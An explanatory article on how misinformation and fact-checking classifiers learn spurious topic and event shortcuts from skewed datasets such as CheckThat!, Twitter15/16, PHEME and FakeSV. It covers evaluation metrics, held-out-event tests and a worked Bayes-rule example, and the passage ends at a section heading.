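# Spurious topical correlations in misinformation classifiers

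## What misinformation classifiers are asked to decide

A misinformation classifier is a program that labels pieces of text, usually social media posts or news articles, to help people find false statements. Developers build most of these programs with machine learning. They collect texts, have people label them, and fit a statistical model that reproduces the labels. The model can learn the wrong pattern when the labels correlate with the subject of the texts. If most posts about one vaccine are labeled "false", a model can score well just by detecting the vaccine's name. It may then flag harmless remarks about the vaccine and miss falsehoods about anything else.

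Misinformation classifiers exist because checking facts by hand is slow. A professional can need several hours or even days to check one claim (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, 2021). Researchers have therefore divided the work into steps and tried to automate each one. *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2024) describes five steps: detecting verifiable statements, ranking them by priority, retrieving evidence, reaching a verdict and explaining it. Much of the research uses data from CheckThat!, a contest held every year since 2018, in which the organisers release labelled texts and teams submit systems. The contest's pipeline has grown over time, and the 2026 version begins with deciding which claims deserve human effort and ends with a new step, writing the full fact-checking article (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues,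 *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, 2026).

### Three decisions about one post

Developers most often ask a text classifier to decide whether a post contains a verifiable claim, whether the claim is check-worthy, or whether it is true.

A verifiable claim is a statement that evidence could show to be true or false. Guo and colleagues give "I woke up at 7 am today" as an example of a claim that is not verifiable, because nobody can collect the evidence. "Cubist art is beautiful" is not verifiable either, because it is a matter of taste. A check-worthy claim is a verifiable claim that matters enough to the public for a fact-checker to spend time on it. "Water is wet" is not check-worthy. A veracity label is the rating, such as "true" or "false", that a dataset gives to a claim, post or article. Some datasets have only two labels, while others copy the graded scales of fact-checking organisations.

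Four invented posts about the same vaccines show how the decisions come apart:

| Post | Verifiable claim? | Check-worthy? | Veracity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The COVID-19 vaccine alters your DNA. | Yes | Yes | False |
| The COVID-19 vaccine cannot alter your DNA. | Yes | Arguably | True |
| Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine comes as an injection. | Yes | No, too trivial | True |
| I feel much better after getting vaccinated. | No | No | None |

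*Identifying the Adoption or Rejection of Misinformation Targeting COVID-19 Vaccines* (2022) lists a version of the claim about DNA among common misconceptions. The claim is false because DNA sits in the cell nucleus, which the vaccines do not enter. The cell breaks down the mRNA in some of the vaccines without copying it into DNA, according to the evidence sheet in *When Truth Misleads* (2026). The first two posts share nearly all their words but have opposite veracity labels, so a classifier that reacts only to "vaccine" and "DNA" cannot tell them apart.

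The last post is a less clear case. In their survey, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga exclude personal experience from verifiable claims. The Qatar Computing Research Institute's *Annotation Instructions Tutorial*, a guide for people labelling pandemic tweets, excludes personal opinions and preferences but accepts personal testimony as a means of verification. An annotator who followed the guide exactly could be unsure how to label someone's report of feeling better.

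In real data the three labels have very different base rates, where a base rate is the share of posts, overall or within one topic, that carry a given label. In a pilot for *Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic in Social Media*, Alam, Dalvi and colleagues (2020) labelled 504 English tweets about the pandemic. They found a verifiable claim in 305, of which they judged 160 worth a professional fact-checker's time and only 37 appeared to contain false information. If a perfect detector of verifiable claims had been used to detect falsehood in these tweets, only about one in eight of those it flagged would have appeared to contain false information.

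The word "appeared" matters because the annotators in that pilot judged how the tweet looked, with help from cues such as a link to a reputable news source, and did not check the facts. In the Arabic verification task in Barrón-Cedeño, Elsayed and colleagues' *Overview of CheckThat! 2020* (2020), by contrast, an expert checked 200 claims against reliable sources, reached a definite verdict on 165, and found only six of those false. Both procedures produce labels that a developer could call "false", but a classifier trained on one set of labels would learn something different from a classifier trained on the other.

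Veracity is also harder to judge from the text alone than the other two decisions. A reader can usually tell from the wording whether a post makes a factual assertion, but whether the assertion is true depends on facts outside the post. Some systems retrieve evidence for this reason. Others guess from the wording, and Guo and colleagues object that these systems miss well-presented misinformation. Such a classifier can use only features that tend to accompany falsehood, such as tone, style and subject.

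### The questions behind the CheckThat! labels

A label means whatever the annotators were answering when they chose it, so the exact questions are worth having. Nakov, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2022), in *Overview of the CLEF-2022 CheckThat! Lab Task 1*, divided the search for relevant tweets into four subtasks:

- Subtask 1A, check-worthiness. Annotators gave their opinion on whether "a professional fact-checker should verify the claim in the tweet".
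- Subtask 1B, verifiable claims. "Does the tweet contain a verifiable factual claim?"
- Subtask 1C, harm. "Is the tweet harmful to the society and why?" The competing systems had to predict only the yes or no.
- Subtask 1D, attention. "Do you think that this tweet should get the attention of a government entity?" Here there were nine possible answers: "no" and eight kinds of "yes", for instance that the tweet blames the authorities or discusses a cure.

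Under the guidance for 1B, verifiable claims include definitions, present or past quantities, checkable predictions, references to laws or procedures, and explicit causal claims. For 1A, annotators were to consider whether the claim was likely to be false, of public interest or harmful, and to rule out anything a layperson could easily check. None of the four labels records whether the claim is true. A separate task that year assessed whether news was true.

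The organisers call the questions about verifiability and harm objective and the other two subjective, but annotator agreement in the pilot by Alam and colleagues only partly fits that division. Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, was above 0.9 for verifiability but only about 0.5 for harm to society. It was 0.8 for check-worthiness, which the organisers class as subjective.

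The label "check-worthy" can rest on different judgements even within one contest. For the Spanish part of subtask 1A, journalists from the fact-checking organisation Newtral labelled politicians' tweets by their own editorial criteria, including the speaker's public standing. In the 2020 English task, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues counted a tweet as check-worthy only if annotators answered "yes" to both the question about a verifiable claim and the one about a professional fact-checker.

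### How a classifier learns and how developers score it

A text classifier contains many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, it receives a labelled post, turns the words into numbers, and uses the weights to compute a score for each possible label. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly so that the correct label would have scored higher. After many rounds over thousands of posts, the weights reflect whatever features of the text went along with each label, without anyone having specified which features to use.

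Most teams in the 2022 contest fine-tuned a language model such as BERT. They took a model that had already learned general patterns of language from a large amount of unlabelled text and trained it further on the labelled tweets. The English data for subtask 1B included 3,324 tweets for training and 251 for the final test, with additional sets for tuning and internal checks.

Developers test a classifier on posts they kept out of its training data, because a model can memorise its training examples. They usually split one collection at random, so the training and test posts come from the same sources and cover the same mix of subjects.

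Test results come down to counts of right and wrong decisions. A false positive is a post that wrongly receives the label the classifier looks for. A false negative is a post that has the property but goes unnoticed. Suppose 1,000 posts include 100 check-worthy ones, and a classifier flags 80 posts, 60 of them correctly. It has made 20 false positives and 40 false negatives, and the standard measures follow:

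- Precision is the share of flagged posts that deserve the flag: 60/80 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of deserving posts that the classifier finds: 60/100 = 0.60.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.67. It stays close to the lower of the two figures. Flagging all 1,000 posts would give perfect recall, a precision of 0.10 and an F1 of only 0.18.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 94 per cent in this example, but a program that flagged nothing would still get 90 per cent. Nakov and colleagues therefore used accuracy only for verifiable claims, where the two labels were fairly balanced, and scored check-worthiness and harm by F1 on the "yes" label.

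A classifier's precision and recall can differ greatly. In *RAVE*, Li and Zubiaga (2025) gave the language model GPT-4o sentences from political debates and had it pick out the verifiable claims from the text alone. Every sentence it picked was a verifiable claim (precision 1.00), but it missed half of the verifiable claims (recall 0.50). On pandemic tweets from CheckThat!, the same method had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81.

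F1 can also be averaged across labels. Macro-F1 weights all labels equally, whereas weighted F1 weights each label by its number of posts, so a common label can dominate the score. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2021 Shared Tasks* (Shaar, Alam and colleagues, 2021) reports weighted F1 for eight English systems that predicted, among other things, whether a tweet appeared to contain false information. On that question, none of the systems scored higher than 0.927, the score for giving every tweet the most common answer.

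Some systems rank posts by check-worthiness instead of sorting them into two classes, and these are usually evaluated by average precision. This is the average of the precision values at each check-worthy post, where precision is the share of posts from the top of the list down to that post that are check-worthy. If the only check-worthy posts in a list of five are in places 1 and 4, the precision values are 1/1 and 2/4, so average precision is 0.75. If they were in places 1 and 2, it would be 1. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of average precision over several lists. Precision at *k* is the share of the top *k* posts that are check-worthy.

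CheckThat! scored its 2020 Arabic ranking task by precision at 30 because the organisers expected a user to check at most 30 claims a week. Under that assumption, a false positive takes up one of the 30 places and possibly a day of someone's work. Sorting the tweets by likes and retweets put about 10 check-worthy claims in the top 30 on average, while the best system, from Accenture, put 21 there.

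A false negative is harder to notice than a false positive, partly because it takes up none of the team's time. When the detector misses a post, the later steps never receive it and the claim keeps circulating unchecked. False positives from veracity classifiers do a different kind of harm, because a platform that acts on the label may put a warning on a true statement or an opinion.

### Topics, shortcuts and spurious correlations

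Here, an event is a single occurrence in the news that spans a short time, such as one celebrity's death. A topic is a broader subject that contains many events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on a benchmark by using an incidental link in the data instead of the property under test. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), where most of the examples involve images. An image classifier may recognise cows on grass but fail on a cow at the beach. In another example, a model seemed able to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was among that hospital's patients. A misinformation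 classifier would learn very little about misinformation if it similarly recognised a post's topic from its vocabulary and relied on the share of false posts within that topic.

Such a rule depends on a spurious correlation, which *idSCD* (2026) defines for text data as an association between keywords and labels that is predictive within a dataset but not causal for the task. In a spurious topical correlation, the keywords are topic words, and their association with a label holds in the training data but not where the classifier is used. Topic is sometimes a fair cue, especially for check-worthiness, which depends partly on public interest in the subject. A shortcut is a rule that a trained model has learned from a spurious correlation, and a model need not exploit every correlation in its data.

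It is hard to tell from a single error whether a model has taken a shortcut. In *Entity-aware Cross-lingual Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking*, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2025) trained a detector of verifiable claims entirely on pandemic tweets. It wrongly flagged a joke by someone who, months after a second Pfizer dose, still had "side effects including perfect health". Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga suggest that disease names can cause such false positives, but also mention long posts and the model's failure to recognise personal experience as possible causes. The joke has the grammar of a factual report and uses pandemic vocabulary, and either could have misled the model.

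An ordinary held-out test also cannot show whether a classifier has learned the intended rule or a shortcut. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, the two can give the same answers as long as the test data resemble the training data. To tell them apart, a researcher has to break the link between topic and label. A held-out-topic test does this by keeping every post on the test topic out of the training data, and a held-out-event test does the same with events. The English tweets of CheckThat! 2022 do not break the link, because the organisers collected them all with pandemic keywords, so a high score on them could come from either the shortcut or the intended rule.

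## How one event comes to dominate a training corpus

Researchers usually build a misinformation corpus by searching for posts about selected events rather than by sampling posts at random. *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) describes the typical procedure. Researchers choose newsworthy events, often from a fact-checking website such as Snopes, and take keywords from the claim about each event. They then search a platform for posts containing those keywords, keep the influential ones and label them. This procedure saves work, but almost any of its steps can create a correlation between a topic and a label.

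### Fact-checkers choose the subjects

The claims on fact-checking websites are not a representative sample of what people say. Gangopadhyay, Schellhammer and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Characteristics, Biases and Evolution of Fact-Checked Claims on the Web*, analysed 65,121 English claims from seven such sites, up to the end of 2022. They trained a classifier to sort the claims into 21 topics and compared the verdicts across topics. Fact-checkers had rated about 71 per cent of the COVID-19 claims false, the highest share for any topic. The figure was 67 per cent for the military and nearly 63 per cent for elections, while claims about business, the economy and education often received mixed ratings. Most of the COVID-19 claims came from two years, with 43 per cent from 2020 and 36 per cent from 2021.

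Fact-checkers have little reason to review a statement that nobody doubts, so most true remarks about COVID-19 never reach their websites. The 71 per cent therefore does not measure how often people say false things about the pandemic, but a model trained on the fact-checked claims still learns it as the base rate for the topic.

The sites also differ in the topics they cover and the verdicts they reach. Factcheck AFP concentrated on COVID-19 in recent years and reported a relatively high number of false claims. TruthOrFiction leaned towards politics and was the only site with more true verdicts than false ones. Pooling just those two would probably produce a corpus in which pandemic words go with "false" and political words with "true", more because of the sites' editorial choices than because of the subjects themselves. The topic figures are approximate because they depend on a topic classifier,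 which assigned some claims from before 2019 to COVID-19 after associating the topic with swine flu and mask-wearing.

Dataset builders have followed the news in much the same way. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Tian and colleagues, 2025) surveys 75 datasets, 36 of which consist of short claims. Sixteen of those 36 focus on health, vaccination or COVID-19, compared with three on politics and one on the environment. Across all 75, the survey lists health or COVID-19 as the topic of 21. Some of these datasets contain only one kind of claim. For instance, all 5,613 entries in ESOC Covid-19 are misinformation. Adding it to a general collection of true and false claims would add thousands of false claims about the pandemic and no true ones.

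### Keyword searches and popular posts

A keyword search finds posts about an event regardless of the views they express. Wu and Hooi observe that the keywords are mostly neutral names of places, people and objects. The method is still in use. *Toward Effective Multi-Domain Rumor Detection in Social Networks Using Domain-Gated Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) introduces PerFact, a Persian dataset built this way from ten events. For one event, a rumour about lithium extraction from Lake Urmia, the search terms included "lake", "earthquake", "explosion" and "Urmia". PerFact is well balanced overall, with 3,839 rumour posts and 4,198 others, but whether "Urmia" predicts a label depends on the balance within each event, which these totals do not show.

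After searching for posts, dataset builders usually keep the most shared ones, which favours big stories. Twitter15 and Twitter16, two of the most widely used rumour datasets, show this effect. Twitter15 has 1,490 source posts (the posts that start a thread of replies and retweets) about 298 events, an average of five per event. Its largest event, the death of the actor Paul Walker, has 80. In both datasets, events with more than five tweets sharing a keyword account for over 70 per cent of the posts, and the searches also returned posts with identical wording.

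PHEME, a collection of Twitter conversations about nine news events, is even more concentrated. Wu and Hooi sampled 973 posts from it, with roughly equal numbers for each label, and 96 per cent of the posts came from five events.

### A corpus with a single topic

The English tweets for CheckThat! 2020 are the extreme case. According to *Overview of CheckThat! 2020 English* (Shaar, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020), the organisers collected tweets in March 2020 that matched "Corona", "covid-19" or any of six hashtags such as #CoronavirusOutbreak, then selected the most retweeted for annotation. Two to five people labelled each tweet independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged 350 of the 962 tweets (36 per cent) check-worthy. The other 612 included a joke, "Everyone coming out of corona as barista", and a prayer for protection from the virus.

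The word "corona" appears under both labels in these tweets, so it is of little use for telling them apart, and a model trained on them need not learn that "corona" means check-worthy. One team replaced "COVID-19" with "Ebola" throughout because its language model had no entry for the newer word. It still came second, with a mean average precision of 0.803 against the winner's 0.806.

The problem starts when a developer combines the corpus with another. Suppose the developer adds 1,000 tweets on other subjects, of which 100 are check-worthy. A tweet from the pandemic set is more than three times as likely to be check-worthy as one of the new tweets, so "corona" becomes a useful clue even though no label has changed.

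Narrower words can cause problems even in the original corpus. Public interest counted towards check-worthiness, and the annotation guidance listed possible cures, case numbers, government measures and conspiracy theories as topics where claims were generally of public interest. "Cure" and "cases" are therefore probably correlated with the positive label. That was reasonable in March 2020, but a model could also treat "cases" as a sign of check-worthiness in a tweet about court cases.

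For that year's Arabic task, the organisers instead chose 15 trending topics and annotated the 500 most popular tweets on each, according to Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues. Of the topics they give as examples, only one has "Coronavirus" in its title. With 500 tweets per topic, none could dominate the dataset, although the share of check-worthy tweets could still vary between topics.

In a pandemic corpus, the topic can also be part of the task. In *NEWSCLAIMS* (Gangi Reddy, Chinthakindi and colleagues, 2021), annotators marked 889 claims in 143 news articles, all related to COVID-19. A sentence counted only if it made a claim about the virus's origin, its transmission, a cure or protection against it, so a system can legitimately use topic words to find these sentences. Relying on topic words would become a shortcut if a developer treated the labels as examples of verifiable claims in general,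 because factual sentences about anything else in those articles count as negatives.

### One label for a whole event

Labelling every post separately is slow, so dataset builders often copy an event's verdict to the posts about it. In these datasets, a rumour is a story that circulates before anyone has confirmed it. It may prove true or false, or remain unverified.

Ma, Gao and Wong built the current versions of Twitter15 and Twitter16 from two earlier collections for *Detect Rumors in Microblog Posts Using Propagation Structure via Kernel Learning* (2017). They used the verdicts of debunking websites to label each event as a non-rumour, true rumour, false rumour or unverified rumour. They then gave each tweet its event's label, except that they labelled a tweet denying a false rumour "true" and a tweet denying a true rumour "false". Tweets about unverified rumours and non-rumours always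 kept the event's label.

The exception allows a false rumour's event to contain some true tweets, but it does not cover a tweet that merely concerns the same subject. Wu and Hooi found an example involving Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. Snopes had rated a claim about the flight false because someone had fabricated the image. The keyword search also returned a tweet linking to an authentic Reuters photograph, which was also labelled "false".

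The 80 Paul Walker posts in Twitter15 show the effect of copying on a large event. All are labelled "true", and 78 contain the words "paul walker". They make up more than a fifth of the dataset's 372 true rumours. If a researcher splits the data at random in the proportions Wu and Hooi used, about 54 of the posts go into the training set and 18 into the test set. A model could classify nearly all of those 18 correctly from the name alone, but it would presumably also label a new hoax about Paul Walker "true".

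TruthSeeker2023 uses a similar method on a much larger scale. According to Thibault and colleagues, its builders started with about 1,400 claims that PolitiFact had rated, searched for tweets by keyword, and had crowdworkers check the results. Each tweet took its label from the matching claim. The dataset has 180,000 tweets, an average of nearly 130 per claim.

The journalists who annotated the PHEME dataset decided for each source tweet whether it was a rumour, as Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues explain in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (2015). They then grouped the rumour tweets into stories, such as "Putin is facing a palace coup", and judged each story true, false or unverified. Every tweet in a story therefore shares a verdict, as in an event-labelled dataset, although a big event can contain many stories. Wu and Hooi are thus only partly right to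 present PHEME as the alternative, a dataset whose annotators labelled posts one by one.

PHEME also shows that a large event can have fairly balanced labels. Its five largest events are breaking news, including the Sydney siege and the Charlie Hebdo shooting. Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga point out in *All-in-one* (2018) that both true updates and false information circulated about different aspects of these crises, which makes the labels more balanced. Each of the four smallest events centres on a single rumour, such as the story that the footballer Michael Essien had caught Ebola, which he denied. "Essien" is therefore likely to be a better clue to the veracity label than "Sydney", even though it appears in far fewer posts.

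### Sources merged to fill a missing class

Fact-checking websites supply many false claims and relatively few true ones, so dataset builders often get true claims from other sources. The Indian Fake News Dataset (IFND) takes its true items from news outlets such as the Tribune and Times Now News, and its false ones from sources such as the fact-checking columns of Alt News and Boomlive. Any difference in style or subject matter between the two groups of outlets then becomes a difference between items labelled "true" and "false".

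Twitter15 and Twitter16 have the same weakness. To balance the four labels, their builders merged tweets from several collections and added news from verified media accounts. Twitter16 takes some of its "true" tweets, and none of its others, from the study by Zubiaga and colleagues. These tweets also drew fewer reactions than the rest, over a shorter time.

Wu and Hooi tested how well such traces predict a post's label. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, without any text, using only the number of comments and reposts each post received and the period over which it received them. It reached 55.6 per cent accuracy on Twitter16, where guessing among four equally common labels would give about 25 per cent. On PHEME, which comes from a single source, its accuracy was only 26.9 per cent. The comparison does not isolate the effect of merging, since true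 and false rumours may really spread differently, but in that case one would expect the two numbers to help somewhat on PHEME as well.

### Wu and Hooi's held-out-event test

Wu and Hooi tested eight existing rumour detectors under two conditions to find out how much they depended on familiar events. Four of the models analyse how a post spreads through replies and reposts, and the other four are language models such as BERT. In the first test, the training and test data shared events, while the second used test events held out from training. The scores are averages over 20 runs.

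| Accuracy (%) | Twitter15 | Twitter16 | PHEME sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight models, events shared | 89.2 | 90.2 | 69.2 |
| Best of eight models, events held out | 42.8 | 44.3 | 43.4 |
| Reaction count and time range only, events held out | 44.2 | 55.6 | 26.9 |
| Best version with publisher style, events held out | 61.8 | 64.9 | 46.3 |

The best accuracy fell by about 46 percentage points on each of the Twitter datasets and by 26 on PHEME. On Twitter16, the weakest of the eight models dropped to 28.8 per cent, barely better than guessing. Most of the models' apparent skill at judging rumours evidently did not carry over to new events.

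The test does not show exactly which clues the models used. Event keywords are an obvious candidate, but a model could also have memorised duplicate posts. Some of the loss in performance might have occurred without any shortcut, because a new event has unfamiliar vocabulary and a different mix of labels.

When the training and test data shared events, all of Wu and Hooi's models did much better on Twitter15 and Twitter16, where tweets take their event's label, than on PHEME. As they write, this fits their hypothesis that event-level labelling adds bias of its own, but there are other explanations. The Twitter datasets contain duplicate posts and merged sources, either of which could raise the scores under any labelling scheme. They also contain far more replies and reposts for a model to learn from, about 623,000 in Twitter15 against 21,000 in the PHEME sample. The contrast in labelling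 is also weaker than it looks, because PHEME's verdicts are themselves copied from stories to tweets. A cleaner experiment would relabel Twitter15 post by post, change nothing else, and see whether the gap between the shared-event and separate-event tests shrinks.

The PHEME figure is also less certain than the others because five events make up nearly the whole sample, and the result depends heavily on which of them are in the test set. *Estimating predictive uncertainty for rumour verification models* (2020) deals with this by testing on each of the nine events in turn while training on the other eight. The mix of true, false and unverified rumours varies greatly between events, so a model that has learned the usual proportions from eight of them can be badly wrong about the ninth.

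### Publisher style as a remedy

Wu and Hooi's remedy, Publisher Style Aggregation, takes into account who is posting. They reason that a human checker would read through a user's page to judge the person's credibility, and the method imitates this. It gathers the publisher's source posts in the dataset, converts their words into vectors, and sums or averages the vectors. A small neural network then extracts recurring patterns from the result, and the method adds these patterns to the representation of the post being checked. Because one publisher usually writes about several events, the patterns should depend less on any single event's vocabulary.

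With events held out, the best version beat the best of the eight older models by 19 points on Twitter15 and 21 on Twitter16, but by only 3 on PHEME. Part of the gain came from the simple underlying classifier, which averages the words of a post and its comments. On its own, it reached 48.7 per cent on Twitter15, ahead of all eight. Publisher style accounts for the rest. It also raised accuracy from 46.6 to 64.0 per cent when Wu and Hooi trained on Twitter15, with overlapping events removed, and tested on Twitter16.

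However, the method may replace one shortcut with another. Wu and Hooi justify it by showing that most publishers in Twitter15 post almost entirely under one label. A publisher's habits therefore predict the label in this dataset for much the same reason that "paul walker" does. The dataset's builders took news items from verified media accounts to fill out the labels, so a model that recognises a news agency's style may only be recognising where the post was collected. Holding out events does not rule this out, because the same publisher can appear in training with one event and in the test with another. The small gain on single-source PHEME is what one would expect if the method relied partly on traces of how posts were collected, but PHEME differs in too many ways for this to be conclusive. A test that held out publishers as well as events would be more informative.

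Even when the link between publisher and veracity is real, a usually reliable account sometimes spreads a false story. A classifier that trusts the account does the most harm in these cases. For future datasets, Wu and Hooi recommend taking all samples from the same source and having experts label each post.

### Lopsided events in video datasets

The same skew appears in newer collections of short news videos. In *Nip Rumors in the Bud*, Lang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that one label outnumbers the other by more than four to one in 85.5 per cent of events in FakeSV, 79.0 per cent in FakeTT and 98.4 per cent in FVC.

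The overall totals do not show this. FakeSV, a dataset of Chinese videos from Douyin and Kuaishou, has 1,810 fake videos and 1,814 real ones, according to *CEVA* (2026), so a developer who checked only those numbers would think it almost perfectly balanced. However, the percentages from Lang and colleagues count events, not videos, and an event with just one video is lopsided by definition. The percentages therefore do not show what share of the videos belongs to large events with a dominant label, whose vocabulary a model is most likely to learn.

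Lang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the people who make fake news, who produce many forgeries about popular subjects and ignore others. If so, better collection methods would not remove it, because some events do attract more fake news than others. The link between an event and a label would still be spurious, because a classifier has to judge new events, where the proportions of real and fake news may be reversed.

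Researchers can at least keep the imbalance from inflating their test scores by splitting the data by event. *CEVA* splits FakeSV and FakeTT this way, with four parts for training and one for testing, so that a model cannot succeed by memorizing near-duplicate footage.

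## How a skewed corpus becomes a rule about keywords

A classifier can learn a rule about keywords even when nothing goes wrong in training. If most posts on one topic carry a label and few posts on other topics do, relying on the topic may be the most accurate way to reproduce the labels. A small invented corpus and Bayes' rule are enough to show how this happens.

### The best classifier for an invented corpus

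Suppose a developer has 10,000 posts and wants to detect verifiable claims. Of these posts, 6,000 concern a pandemic and contain its name, while the other 4,000 cover other subjects and never mention it. The annotators found these labels:

| | Verifiable | Not verifiable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 4,500 | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Other subjects | 500 | 3,500 | 4,000 |
| All posts | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

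Half the posts are labelled verifiable, so the odds that a post is verifiable are 1 to 1 before anyone reads it. By Bayes' rule, finding a term in the post multiplies these odds by the share of verifiable posts that contain the term, divided by the share of other posts that contain it. The pandemic's name appears in 90 per cent of the verifiable posts and 30 per cent of the others, so its presence multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3 = 3. Its absence multiplies them by 0.1/0.7 = 1/7.

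The posts also contain a clue to verifiability itself, such as a figure or a reported event. This content cue appears in two thirds of verifiable posts and one third of other posts, whatever the topic. Its presence multiplies the odds by 2 and its absence by 1/2. Because the cue is equally common in both topics once the label is fixed, the two factors can simply be multiplied together:

| Post | Odds of "verifiable" | Probability | Best guess |
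|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, cue present | 3 × 2 = 6 | 86% | Verifiable |
| Pandemic, cue absent | 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 60% | Verifiable |
| Other subject, cue present | 1/7 × 2 = 2/7 | 22% | Not verifiable |
| Other subject, cue absent | 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14 | 7% | Not verifiable |

The content cue changes the probability but never moves it across 50 per cent, so the most accurate classifier with access to both cues ignores content. It accepts every pandemic post and rejects every other post, which correctly classifies 4,500 + 3,500 = 8,000 posts, or 80 per cent. A classifier that used only the content cue would be right for 67 per cent. A developer who compared the two on held-out posts from the same corpus would choose the keyword rule.

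If the developer then uses the classifier on a platform where half the posts in each topic are verifiable, the keyword rule is right only 50 per cent of the time. The content cue is still right 67 per cent of the time, because its link to the label has not changed.

This content cue can change the decision only if the topic's base rate lies between one third and two thirds. Both base rates here fall outside that range, at 75 per cent for the pandemic and 12.5 per cent for everything else. A cue that appeared in 90 per cent of verifiable posts and 10 per cent of the others would overcome the skew. It would multiply the odds by 9 when present and by 1/9 when absent, enough to reverse the keyword-based decision in both topics, so the best classifier would ignore the topic. Whether a skewed corpus leads to a keyword rule thus depends on how lopsided the topics are and how much evidence of the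 real property the classifier can extract.

### Where the errors fall

In the original corpus, the keyword rule makes 1,500 false positives, all pandemic posts without a verifiable claim, such as opinions, jokes and prayers. It also misses all 500 verifiable claims about other subjects, so its recall on those subjects is zero, although its overall precision is 0.75, recall 0.90 and F1 about 0.82. If the platform has the same number of posts on each topic as the corpus, the rule makes 3,000 false positives and 2,000 false negatives on the platform.

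Ranking the posts by probability would not solve the problem. A pandemic post without the content cue scores 60 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for a post on another subject with the cue. A fact-checker working down the list would have to check all 6,000 pandemic posts before reaching a claim about anything else.

Real classifiers may behave similarly. Sun (2019), in *A Machine Learning Analysis of the Features in Deceptive and Credible News*, trained a classifier on the words of 2,107 articles from 15 credible and 15 fake news websites. It reached 87 per cent accuracy, and the most influential words included "Clinton", "Obama" and "gun". Sun noticed that the classifier tended to do better when the real and fake articles had no topics in common, and suspected that it was classifying topics. This is only a hint, because Sun gives no figures for the comparison.

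Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, tested the idea more directly by making the link between topic and label differ between the training and test data. They compared a detector based on the language model DeBERTa with a control trained on a random sample of the same size. Changing the link lowered accuracy on 12 of 16 datasets, made no difference on two and raised it on two. On Twitter15, accuracy fell from 73.9 to 47.8 per cent. These figures match 17 and 11 correct answers out of 23, so the test set may have been tiny. The results on individual datasets are therefore less informative than the overall pattern.

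### Dominant topics, single topics and merged corpora

In the invented corpus, one topic dominates one label. The 80 Paul Walker posts in Twitter15 are a more extreme example because all are labelled "true". A corpus that covers only one topic causes a different problem.

Suppose the developer keeps only the 6,000 pandemic posts. The pandemic's name now appears in every post under both labels, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and does not help distinguish them. However, the training data has no labelled posts about elections, football or the weather, so the classifier cannot learn which of their words matter. It also learns the topic's base rate. Since three quarters of the posts are verifiable, a classifier with only the content cue would still do best by accepting every post, and it would keep doing so on subjects where verifiable claims are rare.

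Such corpora are common. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga list four multilingual datasets for detecting verifiable claims. Two contain only tweets about COVID-19, a third covers COVID-19 and politics, and the fourth covers only politics.

Even within a single topic, narrower subjects can act as keywords. *g2tmn at Constraint@AAAI2021* (Glazkova, Glazkov and Trifonov, 2020) describes the winning entry in a contest to classify pandemic posts as real or fake. It beat 165 other teams with a weighted F1 of 98.69 per cent. A simpler model that only counted words reached an F1 of 88.39 per cent on the fake posts in the development data, so individual words must have carried a lot of information about the labels. The winning model's mistakes often seemed related to a post's subject. The model sometimes labelled true posts about vaccines or politics as fake, and it often misclassified false reports about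 the number of infections. It may have learned that case counts are usually real, since official tallies are typical of the posts labelled "real". The paper gives examples of these errors but does not count them by subject, so it is unclear how many a subtopic shortcut would explain.

A keyword that doesn't help distinguish the labels in a single-topic corpus can become informative when a developer merges that corpus with others, and the label it predicts depends on which datasets are combined. One entry in the 2020 CheckThat! contest, *QMUL-SDS at CheckThat! 2020* (2020), added PHEME, Twitter15 and Twitter16 to the English pandemic tweets because the official dataset was small and covered only one topic. It labelled rumours as check-worthy and non-rumours as not check-worthy. Only a little over a third of the pandemic tweets were check-worthy, whereas about three quarters of the posts in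 Twitter15 are rumours of some kind. In a mixture of the two, the absence of pandemic words would point towards "check-worthy", the reverse of what happens in the invented corpus.

The clearest measurements of harm from merging data sources come from medical images. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays, first with scans from one source and then with scans from two. They divided the test scans into four groups, by source and by whether the disease was present, and recorded the accuracy in the worst group. Adding the second source lowered that accuracy in 47 of 108 cases, even though the test included scans from that source. The likely reason is the hospital shortcut that Geirhos and colleagues described, since disease rates differed between the sources. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose in the groups where guessing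 from the source would be right and fell where it would be wrong.

The results also depended on how hard the disease was to see. Extra scans nearly always helped with an enlarged heart, which is relatively easy to detect, but often hurt with pneumonia, which is harder. This fits the arithmetic of the invented corpus, where only a strong content cue overrides the keyword.

Dataset builders have become more careful about merging sources, but balancing the labels does not remove every spurious correlation. *MultiCW* (Hyben, Kula et al., 2026) combines several sources into 123,722 texts in 16 languages, with nearly equal numbers of check-worthy and other texts for each language and writing style. Its sources contained no formal texts that were not check-worthy, so it uses sentences from Wikipedia pages about people, places and other entities named in the existing data. This should weaken the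 link between names and labels, but it creates a new one between encyclopedic prose and "not check-worthy". The topics are not strictly balanced, and most of the texts concern politics or health, mainly COVID-19. A separate test set in four other languages has a similar mix of topics, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a classifier will work on new ones.

### Why training favours easy cues

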